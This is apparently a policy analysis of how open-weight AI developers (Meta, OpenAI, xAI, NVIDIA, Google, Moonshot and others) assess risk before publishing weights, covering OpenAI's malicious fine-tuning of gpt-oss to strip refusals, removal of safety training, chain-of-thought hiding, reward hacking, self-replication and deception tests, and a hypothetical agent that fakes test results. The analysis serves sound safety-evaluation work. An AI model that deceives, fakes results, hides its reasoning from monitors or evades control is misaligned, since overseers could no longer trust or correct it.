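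Meta's framework could still cover the example if a criminal deliberately released the model and told it to make money by fraud. There would then be a threat actor, and Meta could use its scam scenario. Meta would test how well the model defrauds people, but would have no particular reason to find out whether the criminal could turn the model off.

Another problem is that the "uniquely enable" standard might cover only the first model able to support itself. Once that model's weights were public, an equally capable model would no longer be unique, even though each further release would give people another model that could get out of control.

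### Criticism and Meta's reasons

The Center for AI Policy, a group that favoured binding safety rules in the United States, responded within three days with *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025). The Center welcomed Meta's admission that some models may be too dangerous to release and its attention to both states and private groups. It objected that the framework dealt only with misuse, which it found strange when experts were predicting that AI agents would be a major trend that year.

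The Center for AI Policy also asked what "uniquely" meant, and whether a model would still count if another model could do the same thing or if a small group of human experts could design the weapon themselves. Meta's definitions partly answer this. The "net new" criterion considers who is acting and at what cost, so a weapon that experts can already make could still be a new danger in the hands of amateurs.

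On a literal reading, a scenario that another model could enable doesn't depend on "this particular model", and Meta includes existing AI models in its baseline for uplift. Meta doesn't explain how to treat a rival model that could help with an attack but whose owner uses filters and account bans to limit misuse. If Meta counted that model as freely available help, it could underestimate the danger of publishing equally capable weights without those protections.

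*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem across the industry. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, so standards could weaken collectively. There is still a reasonable case for comparing a model with its alternatives, since withholding it achieves little if attackers can easily use an equivalent.

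The Center's third complaint was that a model must have all the enabling capabilities before it can cross a threshold, so a model that helps with one important step might be missed. This is only partly right. Meta uses the full set of capabilities to decide whether to investigate if a model could enable a scenario, but a model can reach the high risk threshold by significantly improving performance on key tasks, even if it can't enable the whole scenario. Meta might still miss such a model because it doesn't require an uplift study for every model.

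The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers advanced AI an extinction risk, published a broader criticism in a series of opinion pieces. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer credit Meta with explicitly stating when it would halt development. They mainly object to the "plausible" criterion. They accept that looking for a causal pathway and finding none is some evidence of safety, but not that Meta can then exclude the danger altogether, particularly when the system being tested might one day be an intelligent adversary.

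Collman and colleagues also say that Meta largely fails to acknowledge how easily people can remove safety training from published weights. In the framework, Meta does tell testers to consider the tools and supporting software available to attackers in the "current ecosystem", but people will keep using the weights after better tools appear.

One proposal is for companies to estimate the total risk, including a rough number for dangers that nobody has identified. That number could easily be a guess. Still, estimating it would require Meta to acknowledge that its six outcomes might not cover every danger, and to decide how much unidentified risk it would accept.

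Meta had already given reasons for a narrow framework that serve as its reply to these critics. In the framework, Meta says experts disagree considerably about how AI capabilities will develop and how soon. It wants rules it can test, and it wants to avoid restricting useful models because of a capability that might never lead to harm. In the announcement, Meta adds that its focus protects national security while promoting innovation, and that open-source AI is essential to American technological leadership. It also argues that open release improves safety because outside researchers can examine the models and report what they find.

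These are better reasons to test for weapons and hacking risks first than to have no misalignment category. Outside research is useful, but it comes too late to inform the decision to publish that model.

Other developers were moving towards wider coverage. In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds*, which described an emerging consensus that frameworks should cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; advanced cyber threats; and threats from advanced autonomous behaviour. The report acknowledged that autonomous threats were novel and that methods for assessing them were still developing. Meta had left these threats out of its framework because of similar uncertainty.

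However, companies that included a risk did not necessarily know how to deal with it. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based largely on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. The researchers found measures against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped" across the industry. Companies typically described research directions instead. Most also scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. The scores are based on the written frameworks, which may differ from what the companies do.

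### Llama 4

Meta published the weights of Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick on April 5, 2025, two months after the framework. The model card, which describes the models and their tests, also appears in Microsoft's AI model catalogue, on the page *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*. In the card, Meta lists three critical risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons; child safety; and help with cyberattacks. The framework does not cover child safety, which is consistent with Meta's statement that it assesses other risks separately.

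For weapons, Meta used expert-designed tests to assess whether Llama 4 could meaningfully increase attackers' ability to plan or carry out an attack. It also had red teams try to get dangerous help from the model. For cyberattacks, Meta identified the capabilities an attacker would need and tested Llama 4 and comparable models for them. The tests covered automated attacks, finding and exploiting software flaws, and automating "harmful workflows". These roughly correspond to the framework's three cyber outcomes.

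The *Meta Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models quotes Meta's conclusion that the models "do not introduce risk plausibly enabling catastrophic cyber outcomes". In the same passage, Meta describes the tests for chemical and biological weapons but gives no matching conclusion.

The Llama 4 model card also doesn't rate the models as moderate, high or critical. The framework allowed Meta to release a frontier model only if it was rated moderate, so publishing the weights implied that rating if the framework applied to Llama 4. Meta might instead have decided that the models were not advanced enough for it to apply.

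Stanford CRFM gave Meta credit for naming the risks it considered and for publishing its thresholds. But it found that Meta described its process for assessing the remaining risk without disclosing the results. Meta also published no code or prompts that others could use to repeat the risk tests, and named no outside organisation that evaluated Llama 4 before release. A reader can see that Meta looked for the two kinds of misuse in its framework, but can't tell how close Llama 4 came to the high threshold.

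Meta reported no test for autonomous replication or loss of control. Its work on "harmful workflows" may have measured some of the same skills, such as using software over many steps, but Meta published too little detail to tell. Meta's account of the critical-risk tests also doesn't mention deception, although the framework had named deception as a reason test results might be wrong.

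## OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss, August 2025

OpenAI published far more than Meta had about how it judged an open release. On August 5, 2025, four months after Llama 4, it released the weights of two reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, it trained private copies of the larger model to be as dangerous as it could make them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes the experiment, and the model card summarises it along with OpenAI's other safety tests.

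OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss covered biological and cyber misuse, mostly the same risks as Meta's framework, and left out AI self-improvement. The model card contains no test for deception.

### Why OpenAI attacked its own model

Developers of earlier open-weight models estimated potential harm by reporting how often a model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues point out that this describes only the version the developer released. A determined attacker will train the model further, so the researchers think the developer should do so first and measure the result.

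One of OpenAI's tests was a set of long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released gpt-oss-120b scored zero because it refused to answer. After retraining, it scored above the expert baseline of roughly 20%.

Wallace and colleagues call the method malicious fine-tuning. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialised data, a computing budget of a million dollars or more, and good infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful answers). This attacker couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch, but could do a lot of extra training on a finished one. OpenAI simulated the attack with the training system it uses for its own reasoning models, so the simulated attack was probably stronger than most real ones would be.

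Preparing some of the training data also took more expertise than a novice is likely to have. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The experiment therefore estimates the most help a novice could get from a model that an expert had already retrained.

The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero. With some adjustment, it kept its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

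OpenAI then trained separate copies of gpt-oss for biology and cybersecurity. It trained the biology copy to search the web while reasoning and gave it specialist training material, including laboratory procedures with deliberate mistakes. It trained the cybersecurity copy as a coding agent on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which contestants exploit a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. OpenAI published only an outline of these methods and did not release the retrained models.

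### Biology: strong on paper, weaker on laboratory mistakes

Wallace and colleagues compared the biology copy with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what someone could get from a closed model by jailbreaking it with prompts that get around its refusals, or by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts.

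OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so scoring below o3 suggested that gpt-oss was too. But o3 may have been close to the High threshold, since in July 2025 OpenAI had started treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology and chemistry.

| Test | What it measures | Expert baseline | Retrained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Retrained gpt-oss compared with open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
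| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about creating biological threats | About 20% | Lower | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in writing | 80% for the experts' consensus answers | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding mistakes in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
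| TroubleshootingBench | Finding mistakes in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Lower | Significantly above all three |

The retrained model answered written questions well but was worse at working out why an experiment had failed. It stayed below the expert baseline on ProtocolQA even though the researchers had given it extra practice at that skill. OpenAI also notes in the model card that gpt-oss handles only text, which limits its use in laboratory work that depends on images.

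For TroubleshootingBench, a new benchmark, PhD scientists wrote down procedures they had used that were not available online, which made it harder for a model to do well by remembering a published answer. The scientists then introduced mistakes into the procedures and described the failed results. OpenAI tested models and 12 other experts on 52 questions, one for each procedure.

Wallace and colleagues scored the retrained model one point above o3 on the Tacit Knowledge test, whereas the model card lists o3 as the best performer. Wallace's team tested a nearly finished version of gpt-oss and OpenAI tested the release version for the card, which may explain the difference. A one-point difference in either direction would not change the conclusion.

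SecureBio, a non-profit focused on biological risks, worked with OpenAI on four more tests. On average, the retrained model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. In its summary of SecureBio's wider assessment, which included red-teaming, OpenAI says the model remained below o3 in reliability and depth.

The researchers also tried running the model many times and taking the most common answer, but this didn't raise its scores. So too little computing time doesn't seem to explain the biology results.

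OpenAI's researchers were less sure about the effect of training data. OpenAI had filtered out hazardous biological material and roughly halved the data from several biology datasets. Even so, gpt-oss performed about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in this way.

Reducing the biology data therefore achieved little as a safeguard. Wallace and colleagues see a possible advantage in this, since attackers might also gain little from putting the data back. But they did not test that possibility, and they list further training on the filtered documents as one way their experiment could have underestimated the danger. Casper and colleagues reported durable safeguards from removing a whole scientific field, a much stronger measure than halving some datasets.

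### Cybersecurity: almost no gain from retraining

Wallace and colleagues expected most catastrophic cyber harm to come from advanced attackers who use AI to automate their operations. They therefore tested whether the model could do the work itself, using capture-the-flag challenges it had not trained on and five simulated computer networks. OpenAI rated the difficulty of four networks as light and one as medium. The researchers compared the model only with o3.

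Retraining slightly raised the score on professional-level challenges, but the gain was within the margin of error. According to the model card, the cybersecurity copy scored three percentage points below o3.

No model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without help. Wallace and colleagues imply that hints led to some successes, while OpenAI says in the model card that no model succeeded even with hints.

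The reasons for the small gain are fairly clear. The original gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tests, so removing refusals made no difference. Web access didn't help much either, because the retrained model did not try to browse in 74% of cases and found something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from misjudging time limits, mishandling tools and giving up on promising approaches, problems that had little to do with hacking.

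The researchers tried several other methods, such as imitating successful solutions from another model and choosing the best of several possible next steps, but none added more than four percentage points. They also estimated that solving 75% of the professional-level challenges would take 367 attempts per challenge. A well-funded group searching open-source code for flaws might accept that, but that many attempts on a live network would probably attract attention.

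These scores are still lower bounds. The training set contained no real examples of zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Wallace and colleagues used simple tools, although other researchers had improved performance by dividing a task among several agents. I expect a determined attacker to do somewhat better, but a model that fails every light scenario is far from being able to run an advanced attack on its own.

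### The two questions that decided the release

OpenAI first asked whether attackers could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. Its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the experiment and concluded that the model stayed below High in both areas, even after training with OpenAI's best methods.

OpenAI also asked whether publishing the weights would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. It concluded this was unlikely, because on most tests at least one existing open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. OpenAI assessed this marginal risk only for biology and published no comparison with other open models in cybersecurity.

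The comparison was uneven in a way that probably exaggerated the extra risk from gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues did not maliciously fine-tune the other open models and mostly tested them without web browsing. Those models might have scored higher with the same treatment as gpt-oss.

OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art also depended on what other companies released that summer. At first OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during the testing, and OpenAI then cited them as confirmation. Including them was reasonable, but the same weights would have looked like a bigger step if OpenAI had finished testing a few weeks earlier.

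Wallace and colleagues share Tse and colleagues' worry about small steps adding up, and they say developers should also consider absolute risk. OpenAI's first question helps because it is about how the model compares with a threshold, not just with rival models.

The answer to neither question automatically determined whether OpenAI would release gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues say only that their results "contributed to" the decision. In the abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, they no longer mention the decision and instead say that the net new harm from the release is limited.

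### Self-improvement got only the ordinary tests

To test self-improvement, OpenAI gave the default gpt-oss models three sets of tasks:

- SWE-bench Verified, in which a model fixes real software problems;
- OpenAI PRs, in which it reproduces code changes made by OpenAI's own staff;
- PaperBench, in which it tries to replicate published AI research from scratch.

The gpt-oss models scored two percentage points below o4-mini on the staff code changes. OpenAI reports that o3 and o4-mini still performed best across the three sets, and that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the company's indicative threshold for High.

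Wallace and colleagues say they left self-improvement out of the worst-case experiment because the model was "not close to high capability" and they thought a little more fine-tuning was unlikely to improve the relevant skills much.

The first reason can't explain the choice by itself. Wallace and colleagues also describe the frontier models of the time as solidly below High in cybersecurity, yet they ran the full experiment for cybersecurity. OpenAI must have seen a plausible chance of fine-tuning gpt-oss to High in cybersecurity but not in self-improvement.

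That prediction was probably right. The cybersecurity copy failed mostly because its general skills as an agent were weak, and training on hundreds of challenges barely helped. AI research needs many of the same skills. But this evidence is indirect, and OpenAI did not test the prediction with even a small fine-tuning experiment on research tasks.

Self-improvement also fits poorly into a test built around an attacker. A company may fine-tune gpt-oss to do AI research for ordinary commercial reasons, without intending harm. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that harmless training in science or security can increase dangerous abilities as a by-product, and they could have asked whether training in AI research can do the same.

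### What the model card reports about unintended behaviour

Apart from the Preparedness tests, OpenAI checked the default models for disallowed content, resistance to jailbreaks, handling of conflicting instructions, factual errors and social bias. It reported no tests of whether the models deceive people, deliberately underperform, sabotage their work or resist being shut down.

Some of the results concern behaviour that a developer would not want. A business that builds a product on gpt-oss can give the model instructions meant to take priority over a user's. In one test, the user tried to make the model say "access granted" against those instructions. The larger gpt-oss model resisted 78% of the time and the smaller one 64%, compared with 92% for o4-mini. OpenAI said it needed more research to understand why, and pointed out that developers could fine-tune the models to be more robust.

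The models also made things up more often than o4-mini. On questions about people, gpt-oss-120b gave wrong answers 49% of the time and o4-mini 36%. OpenAI expected this because smaller models have less knowledge. These wrong answers aren't evidence of deception, since the test doesn't show whether the model had the right answer and concealed it.

OpenAI came closest to addressing misalignment in how it handled the models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. Its earlier research had found that a model penalised for "bad thoughts" can learn to hide them while still misbehaving. OpenAI therefore put no direct training pressure on the reasoning of either gpt-oss model, hoping that other developers could monitor it.

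This precaution is useful, but it is not a release criterion. OpenAI did not report checking the models' reasoning for deceptive plans before publishing the weights.

### Maximum capability and ordinary behaviour

Malicious fine-tuning measures what a model can do after someone has trained it for misuse. The method starts by changing the model's tendency to refuse, so the retrained copy is poor evidence of how the original behaves when nobody is attacking it.

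Suppose two coding agents are equally good at capture-the-flag challenges, but one reports honestly when it can't finish a job and the other invents test results and says that everything works. They would get the same score, because only solved challenges count. A low score wouldn't rule out dishonesty either, since inventing test results takes little hacking skill.

Low capability gives some reassurance about the most extreme outcomes. A model that can't break into a simple simulated network would have trouble escaping a well-defended company or hiding on other people's computers. Under OpenAI's framework, this is a claim that the model cannot carry out the harmful task autonomously, and it was a fairly strong argument for gpt-oss in 2025. But the tests supported it only for hacking, and neither Wallace and colleagues nor OpenAI, in its model card, applied the argument to loss of control.

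OpenAI could have extended its method to test the capabilities behind that risk. For example, it could have trained a copy of the model to evade monitoring or to underperform without detection, then measured how well the copy succeeded. To test the model's propensity to do these things, OpenAI would have had to examine the released version, which many people run unchanged, although others can retrain it.

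### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to comment on the method before it finished the experiment. The reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI says it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they marked as highly urgent.

METR published its own account of its review in October 2025. It had examined whether OpenAI's method could show that a malicious actor could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b past the High thresholds in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

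OpenAI's guidelines also required the reviewers' recommendations to concern additional evaluations or better ways of drawing out dangerous capabilities, be relevant to catastrophic risk, and be feasible within 14 business days using data that OpenAI could obtain. METR saw an early draft of the paper, details of the training data, and transcripts from tests of a maliciously fine-tuned o4-mini. METR gave its advice before OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b.

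METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations and classed six as highly urgent:

| METR's urgent recommendation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Check that ProtocolQA gives reliable results | Fixed problems that had inflated scores and reran all the models |
| Train on biology data more like ProtocolQA | Added laboratory procedures with deliberate mistakes |
| Show how results change with more computing at test time | Published plots |
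| State what resources the imagined attacker has | Defined the attacker's skills, data and budget |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Reported results for a copy trained only not to refuse |
| Publish and justify clear criteria for High | Explained the value of ProtocolQA, but published no clear criteria |

METR counts the first five as implemented and the last as partially addressed. It says OpenAI reported adopting nine of the 17, though METR's table adds up to eight.

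ProtocolQA received so much attention because it was the only one of the four biology tests METR considered on which o3 had not exceeded the expert baseline. A small error in ProtocolQA could therefore affect whether a model seemed close to High. A reviewer had suggested dropping it from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly, but OpenAI kept it on the grounds that no other test gave the same information.

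The missing criteria matter more than the other recommendations OpenAI did not adopt. On the Tacit Knowledge test, for example, every model beat the 80th-percentile expert score of 63%, and none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. OpenAI has not published which of these scores a model would have to beat, or on how many tests, to count as High. Instead it describes a "holistic process" that also considers threat models and safeguards.

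When METR raised this again after publication, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. Outsiders can therefore check much of the method, but not how OpenAI concluded from the scores that gpt-oss stayed below High.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its post to OpenAI for approval. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the draft and published versions of the paper. OpenAI treats the contents of drafts as confidential.

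METR also points out that the experiment did not cover people with more resources than the imagined attacker. It gives the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains the model for legitimate work and publishes the new weights, which others then develop further. This process could make gpt-oss more dangerous without any malicious expert, but the threat model did not include it.

METR made six urgent recommendations, none of which was to test for autonomy or misalignment. This reflects the job OpenAI gave METR and doesn't mean METR thought those risks were unimportant.

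### OpenAI's later open weights

OpenAI has published more open weights since August 2025, but for narrower purposes. In October it released gpt-oss-safeguard in two sizes. These models are fine-tuned from gpt-oss to read a written policy and decide whether a text breaks it.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports no new malicious fine-tuning tests. OpenAI had added no biological or cybersecurity data in training these models, so it decided that the worst-case results for gpt-oss also applied to them. This is reasonable for misuse, since someone who wanted a dangerous model could start from gpt-oss.

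Worst-case testing is less helpful for assessing unintended behaviour, which can change when a developer trains a model for a new task. OpenAI repeated its ordinary tests in a chat setting, although it advised against using the models for chat. The smaller model's success rate in the "access granted" test fell from 64% to 51%. OpenAI again reported no tests for deception or autonomy.

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a much smaller model that finds names, addresses, passwords and other private information in text. In the model card, OpenAI (2026) discusses missed information, unnecessary redaction and the danger of relying on the tool too much, but doesn't mention the Preparedness Framework or malicious fine-tuning. That seems proportionate for a model that labels text rather than writing it and can run on a laptop.

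OpenAI's list of releases from July 9 to November 4, 2026, contains no open-weight model. Neither gpt-oss-safeguard nor Privacy Filter was a new general-purpose model, so OpenAI had little reason to repeat or widen the 2025 experiment for either.

A new open-weight model near the current frontier would be much harder to clear. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), OpenAI treats all three models in the family as High in both cybersecurity and biology and chemistry, including Luna, the cheapest. If OpenAI wanted to publish weights with similar abilities, the answer to its first release question would be yes even before any malicious fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues had written that even small open models might reach High if progress continued, and that developers would then need new safeguards, such as ways to stop users from training a model for particular tasks.

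## Other open-weight developers' policies, 2025 and 2026

Not all developers that publish weights limited their frameworks to misuse. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, included loss of control in its framework from the first draft, and NVIDIA gives a model a higher risk rating the more autonomously it works. Four other well-known open-weight developers, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, were missing from METR's December 2025 count of companies with published safety policies.

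### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI offers its Grok models mainly through its own services but has published the weights of some older ones. xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025) appeared in February 2025, the same month as Meta's framework, and covered both malicious use and loss of control. It applied only to future models that were not yet in development, and xAI planned to update it within three months.

The version dated August 20 (xAI, 2025) kept both categories and set numerical thresholds. For loss of control, the limit was a 50% rate of lying on MASK, a benchmark whose prompts push a model to support a particular conclusion. This was a release threshold for propensity, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI did not have.

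xAI's MASK threshold was weak. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a commentary, objects that MASK measures whether a model will lie when its instructions call for it, which has little to do with whether it pursues its own goals. A model might also behave well only because it recognises the test. Evasive answers don't count as lies, so a model can pass while rarely being honest. Grok 2, for example, lied 63% of the time and was honest 14%.

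xAI exceeded its own limit almost immediately. The week after publishing the framework, it announced Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, as *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reports. xAI argued that the model had weaker dual-use capabilities than Grok 4, and that few people would use a coding model as a general assistant.

The first reason is somewhat persuasive, since a weaker model can do less damage. The second is hard to accept because coding agents run commands on people's computers, and anyone who leaves one unattended depends on its reports being honest.

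xAI also published the weights of Grok 2.5, its best model of the previous year, on August 23. If that version was as dishonest as the Grok 2 model in the MASK results, it would have failed the limit in a framework dated three days earlier. xAI may have meant the limit only for new models, but an old model's weights are just as impossible to recall.

### What became of xAI's threshold

xAI (2025) revised its framework in December 2025 to comply with California's frontier AI law, and kept malicious use and loss of control as the two main categories. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) follows the same division and separately assesses the model's capabilities in weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation.

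xAI's June 2026 framework covers four risk domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's code of practice requires developers to assess the same four. The framework allows public release only if the risk in each domain is acceptable, so loss-of-control risk can in principle block a model's release (xAI, 2026).

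xAI's new framework names no honesty benchmark and sets no numerical threshold for loss of control. xAI promises to use "a set of benchmarks", simulated deployments and monitoring, and makes the final decision by judging the evidence as a whole. The MASK threshold was so poor that dropping it may not have made anyone less safe, but outsiders will now find it harder to notice when xAI releases a model that fails.

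xAI calls exact loss-of-control scenarios "speculative and difficult to precisely specify". It argues that many of them depend on abilities it already tracks for misuse, such as the hacking skill a model would need to copy itself across servers. This is a good reason to share capability tests between the two risks, but the safeguards don't carry over so easily. Training a model to refuse a criminal's request doesn't stop it from hacking when nobody has asked it to. xAI partly allows for this by also measuring deception and sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user.

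xAI has no specific rule for open weights. It says its safeguards take a model's "release and distribution strategy" into account, but most of those it lists need a host: system prompts, filters, restricted features, account closures and shutdown. The exception is safety training, which users can remove.

### NVIDIA's autonomy rating

NVIDIA publishes the weights of its Nemotron models. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) lists four hazards that frontier models may present: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. The list is longer than Meta's 2025 list, but it also leaves out loss of control.

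A model's autonomy affects how closely NVIDIA examines it. The company scores each model from 1 to 5 on intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and the highest score becomes the model's risk category. A model that only answers requests through an API gets 1 for autonomy, while an agent that acts without the user's approval gets 5. A category 5 model needs a detailed risk assessment and approval from an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee.

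The committee that approves models could presumably also reject one because of its autonomy, but NVIDIA doesn't specify when it must. NVIDIA also allows a lower category if technical restrictions keep the model within the conditions NVIDIA tested it in. This doesn't work well for open weights, because anyone can download a model that NVIDIA rated as a text generator and build an unsupervised agent with it.

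For the detailed assessment, NVIDIA scores each hazard with a formula:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 to 4 and each of the other terms from 0.5 to 2, with higher numbers for hazards that last longer, start faster, or are harder to detect or predict. The score can range from 1 to 64. Suppose NVIDIA assessed the hazard of a model copying itself onto outside servers. It might assign 1 for very low probability, 2 for permanent duration, 0.5 for gradual onset, 1 for being hard to detect and 2 for being random. The score would be 1 × (2 + 0.5) × (1 + 2), or 7.5.

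That is low for something permanent and possibly disastrous, partly because the formula has no term for how many people the hazard would hurt. The formula is a reasonable way to compare the ordinary faults of many products, but it gives little weight to rare catastrophes.

Simkin and colleagues also give a disinformation example in which three controls reduce the score from 49 to 5. Two of them, blocking toxic prompts and limiting the number of requests, work only if whoever runs the model keeps them switched on. Simkin and colleagues acknowledge that there are fewer ways to reduce risk when a model is available for download.

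NVIDIA said in the same document that it was not developing any frontier models, which it defined as general-purpose models that exceed the most advanced existing ones. In June 2026 it published the weights of Nemotron 3 Ultra, which NVIDIA (2026) describes as "frontier-scale" and designed for complex work by AI agents. These statements are compatible because Nemotron trailed other open-weight models on several tests, including SWE-bench Verified, where it solved 71.9% of the problems and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 74.0%. But under this definition, a developer that always stays slightly behind the leaders never has a frontier model, however capable its models become.

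The benchmark table in NVIDIA's model card covers coding, reasoning, long documents, languages and chat, but has no test for weapons, hacking or loss of control. NVIDIA tells downstream developers to check that the model suits their purpose and to deal with "unforeseen product misuse".

### Gemma and the tests Google ran on stronger models

Google reported an autonomy test for an open-weight model before Meta published a framework. Its 2024 technical report on Gemma 2 describes tests of whether the largest version could copy itself and acquire resources, using tasks such as setting up a language model on a cloud server. Gemma 2 completed more of the intermediate steps than Gemini 1.0 Ultra, an earlier closed model, but failed even the easiest full task, installing a Bitcoin wallet.

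When Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025, it said that tests of more capable models often inform its assessment of less capable ones. But it tested Gemma 3 itself for misuse involving harmful substances, because the model had become better at science, and judged the risk low.

Under this approach, Google DeepMind's general framework, which includes thresholds for deceptive reasoning, would apply to Gemma mainly through tests of Gemini. Gemini's results can stand in for tests of Gemma if Gemini passes because it lacks a dangerous ability, since a weaker model probably lacks it too, but not if Gemini passes because Google monitors its reasoning.

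### Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot

Mistral promised in Seoul to publish a framework by early 2025. It has also signed the EU code, which requires it to assess loss of control for its most capable models. The three Chinese companies were not among the original Seoul signatories. All four companies may have internal rules, but outsiders can't check a release against rules that aren't public.

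Mistral leaves much of the responsibility for safety to whoever runs its models. ConductAtlas, a site that analyses companies' documents, reports that the model card for Mistral Medium 3.5 makes deployers responsible for safety controls without setting a minimum standard. Mistral prohibits uses such as weapons development, but ConductAtlas notes that enforcing those bans on open weights depends on the deployers' controls. Such terms might deter a law-abiding company, but they don't require Mistral's model to pass a test before release.

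A developer can also make a safety decision about one model without having a general framework. Z.AI, the Chinese company formerly known as Zhipu, delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.AI also studied reward hacking during training and tried to prevent it, but only the cybersecurity risk delayed the release. Reward hacking is a form of misalignment in which a model earns a reward through a loophole instead of doing the task.

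### The Shanghai framework

Chinese developers had a broader framework to follow. In July 2025 Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which covers loss of control as well as misuse. Its "yellow line" thresholds are early warnings, and its "red line" thresholds mark unacceptable risks.

The laboratory and its collaborators applied this approach to existing open and closed models in a technical report that month. They tested for autonomous AI research, self-replication, strategic deception and collusion between models, along with hacking, weapons and manipulation. No model crossed a red line, but some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for self-replication or deception.

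Most of these tests were of models that other organisations had already released. There is no public sign that DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot uses the framework to decide its own releases, so a yellow result doesn't oblige any of them to act. The tests do show that open-weight developers could have set at least rough thresholds for these risks in 2025.

Concordia AI later chose a narrower scope for open weights by leaving loss of control off the list of risks in its November 2026 framework with Z.AI.

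### Kimi K3.1 Pro: removing hacking material before release

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the clearest recent example of a model with a misuse safeguard designed for open weights. The company launched the model on its own services in October 2026 and published the weights in early November. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the later stage in which a developer teaches a model particular kinds of work.

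As Moonshot increased this training, the model steadily became better at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises the company's explanation. Nobody had set out to teach the model to hack, but the general data for mid-training (an intermediate stage) included security material, and the reinforcement learning included security tasks. Moonshot removed both for the open-weight release and kept the general coding tasks.

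It then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual defences on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing.

| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33% |
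| K3.1 Pro without the data removal | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |

For both K3.1 Pro figures, a task counts as solved if the model succeeded within three attempts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the figure for K3.

The new training raised K3's score by 57.5 percentage points, and the removal lowered it by only 9.5, about a sixth of the gain. Although the removal doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, K3.1 Pro is still a far better hacking tool than K3.

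One advantage of this safeguard is that users can't simply switch it off. Moonshot never taught the model the missing material, so an attacker would have to supply it. It is unclear how hard that would be, because the published comparison covers only the model as released. Unlike OpenAI with gpt-oss, Moonshot did not report trying to restore the lost ability through malicious fine-tuning. The model lost little ability in any case.

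The effect was probably small because hacking is so closely related to programming. Moonshot sells the model for programming, so it couldn't use the more durable safeguard that Casper and colleagues describe, which is to remove a whole field from the training data.

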